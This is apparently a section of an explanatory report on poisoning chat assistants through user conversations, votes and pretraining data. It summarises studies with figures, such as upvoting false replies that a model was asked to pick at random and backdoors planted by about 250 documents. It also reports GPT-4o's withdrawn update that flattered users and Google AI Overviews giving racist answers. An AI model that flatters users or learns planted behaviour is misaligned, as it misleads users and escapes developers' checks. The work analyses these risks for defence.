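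In another incident that month, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, gave racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people, according to *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026). The cause is unclear, but it could be training data, web pages that the system consulted, or the wording of the search.

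### Do today's assistants learn from conversations?

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that the setting allowing this is on by default for free and paid personal accounts. An attacker who wants to contribute training data to ChatGPT therefore needs only a free account with the setting left on. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business and education plans or from its API. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train Claude on the conversations of consumer users who allowed it.

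OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it applies safeguards throughout training. Whether these would stop an injection attack depends on how much reworded abuse they miss and how OpenAI uses the conversations.

The second point matters because Weeks and colleagues' attack only works on a chatbot that learns to copy its users. Xu and colleagues explain that copying suits conversations in which both sides play similar roles, but not ones in which people give a chatbot instructions, because nobody wants the chatbot to give instructions back. Developers of assistants have more reason to train them on their own replies and use people's reactions to decide which replies to reinforce. Training would then use a user's insult as context or as a sign that the previous reply was bad, not as an example to imitate.

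If developers did copy users' messages, they would collect plenty of abuse without any attacker. The Ukrainian news article *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026) describes a study of 8 million messages to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, in which a third of users regularly swore at or insulted the chatbot. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) gives a milder version of the result, that a third of US users have sworn at or insulted the chatbot. The figure is a share of users, so the share of messages that are abusive could be much smaller.

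### Poisoning through votes

An attacker who can't write a model's replies can still vote on them, as *LLM Hypnosis* by Hillel and colleagues shows. To get the model to produce a false statement, the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then upvotes the reply if it gives the false statement and downvotes it if it gives the true one.

The random choice ensures that the model sometimes produces the false statement, so the attacker has something to upvote. It also keeps the model from always producing it, in which case the upvote would teach the model very little, because training changes a model most when the outcome is uncertain.

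Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. One attack concerned an imaginary animal. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 5% of the time. After the most effective version of the attack, it did so 65% of the time. A similar attack with fake financial news raised the rate from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

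The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The false facts and fake news had no effect with up to 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. But insecure code appeared in 60% of answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something a model can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

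They also say the attack works comparably well with direct preference optimisation, the method Optimus uses. Their figures of 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones don't support this, so the choice of training method may matter more than they suggest.

This study didn't test whether the attack could make the model abusive, but there are reasons to expect that it could. A language model can already produce insults, just as it can produce insecure code, and an attacker could use a query-time attack to draw out a toxic reply and then upvote it. However, safety training makes toxic replies less likely, and the model might learn to give them only in strange conversations like the ones that produced them. The false facts did carry over from the attacker's odd requests to plain questions, so toxic replies might also carry over to ordinary conversations.

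The models in these training experiments had 7 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make the same random choices, and it produced the attacker's text 43% of the time. They could not retrain GPT-5 or test the safeguards a company might apply to votes.

### What real users reward

Most users aren't trying to poison the chatbot, but their votes don't reliably indicate which replies are safe. On BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers judged 89.7% of the replies that users had liked good, compared with 82.5% of replies without a vote. They judged 19% of liked replies bad in adversarial conversations, compared with 8% in ordinary ones. "Bad" includes nonsense as well as rudeness, so these figures don't show how often users rewarded toxic replies.

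Users marked about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, whereas crowdworkers judged 1.1% of a sample to be inappropriate. Crowdworkers thought 46% of the replies users had marked were good. A reward model trained only on users' votes correctly classified messages as safe or unsafe 79.4% of the time. Adding crowdworkers' labels and existing safety datasets raised this to 98.2%. One way Ju and colleagues tried to filter out trolls was to remove users whose votes often disagreed with the model's predictions, but this had almost no effect on the 98.2% figure.

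In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had included a new training signal based on users' upvotes and downvotes, which had helped weaken the signal that limited this behaviour. No attacker was involved. Although flattery isn't abuse, Cheruvu and colleagues counted agreement with a toxic remark as toxicity in their experiments, so a model that learns to please hostile users could become more toxic by that definition.

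### Poison in pretraining data

An attacker can avoid both conversations and votes by publishing text that developers later collect for pretraining. Developers then train the model further to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, so the poison has to survive that training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then gave them safety training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, one made it reveal earlier parts of the conversation, and one biased its opinions or beliefs. The fourth, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not survive safety training. This is discouraging for an attacker who wants to make a model abusive, because safety training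 directly targets harmful replies but does little to remove a preference for one product over another.

A tenth of a percent of a pretraining dataset is still a vast amount of text, but an attacker may need far less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

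Hillel and colleagues saw the same thing with votes. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. They suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't correct the model because it concerns other subjects.

This explanation also suggests that the rule might fail for indiscriminate attacks. A rare trigger appears almost only in the poisoned examples, so more clean data adds few examples that contradict them. In an indiscriminate attack, however, every polite conversation teaches the chatbot to answer clean contexts politely. This is probably why polite users saw almost no abuse at a 1% injection rate in Weeks and colleagues' experiment. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter most for backdoors, and their share for attacks on polite users. Weeks and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because all their training sets were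 the same size.

If so, having millions of benign users would protect an assistant from general rudeness much better than from a hidden trigger.

### What researchers have tested on current models

The strongest evidence that toxic training data affects a modern kind of assistant comes from LLaMA-2-Chat, which learned offensive language despite its safety training. Newer models have more elaborate safety training, which might protect them better, but they are also better at learning from a few examples, which could help an attacker. Most of the experiments on newer models concern other kinds of harm.

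| Finding | Most recent models tested | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Users can draw abuse from a chatbot without changing it | Grok, in public use in 2026 | How often people who don't seek abuse receive it |
| Fine-tuning on toxic conversations makes a chatbot toxic | LLaMA-2-Chat | That newer assistants would learn as readily, or would insult polite users |
| An attacker posing as a user can make a retrained chatbot toxic | DD-BART and the medium BlenderBot | That this works on assistants that don't copy users' messages |
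| A trigger can switch on unwanted behaviour in a chat model | Small open models such as Qwen3-8B | That the behaviour could be varied insults |
| One user's votes can change a model for everyone | Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B | That votes could teach abuse, or would get past a company's screening |
| Poison in pretraining data can survive safety training | Models of up to 7 billion parameters | That planted abuse would survive, or that larger models are equally vulnerable |
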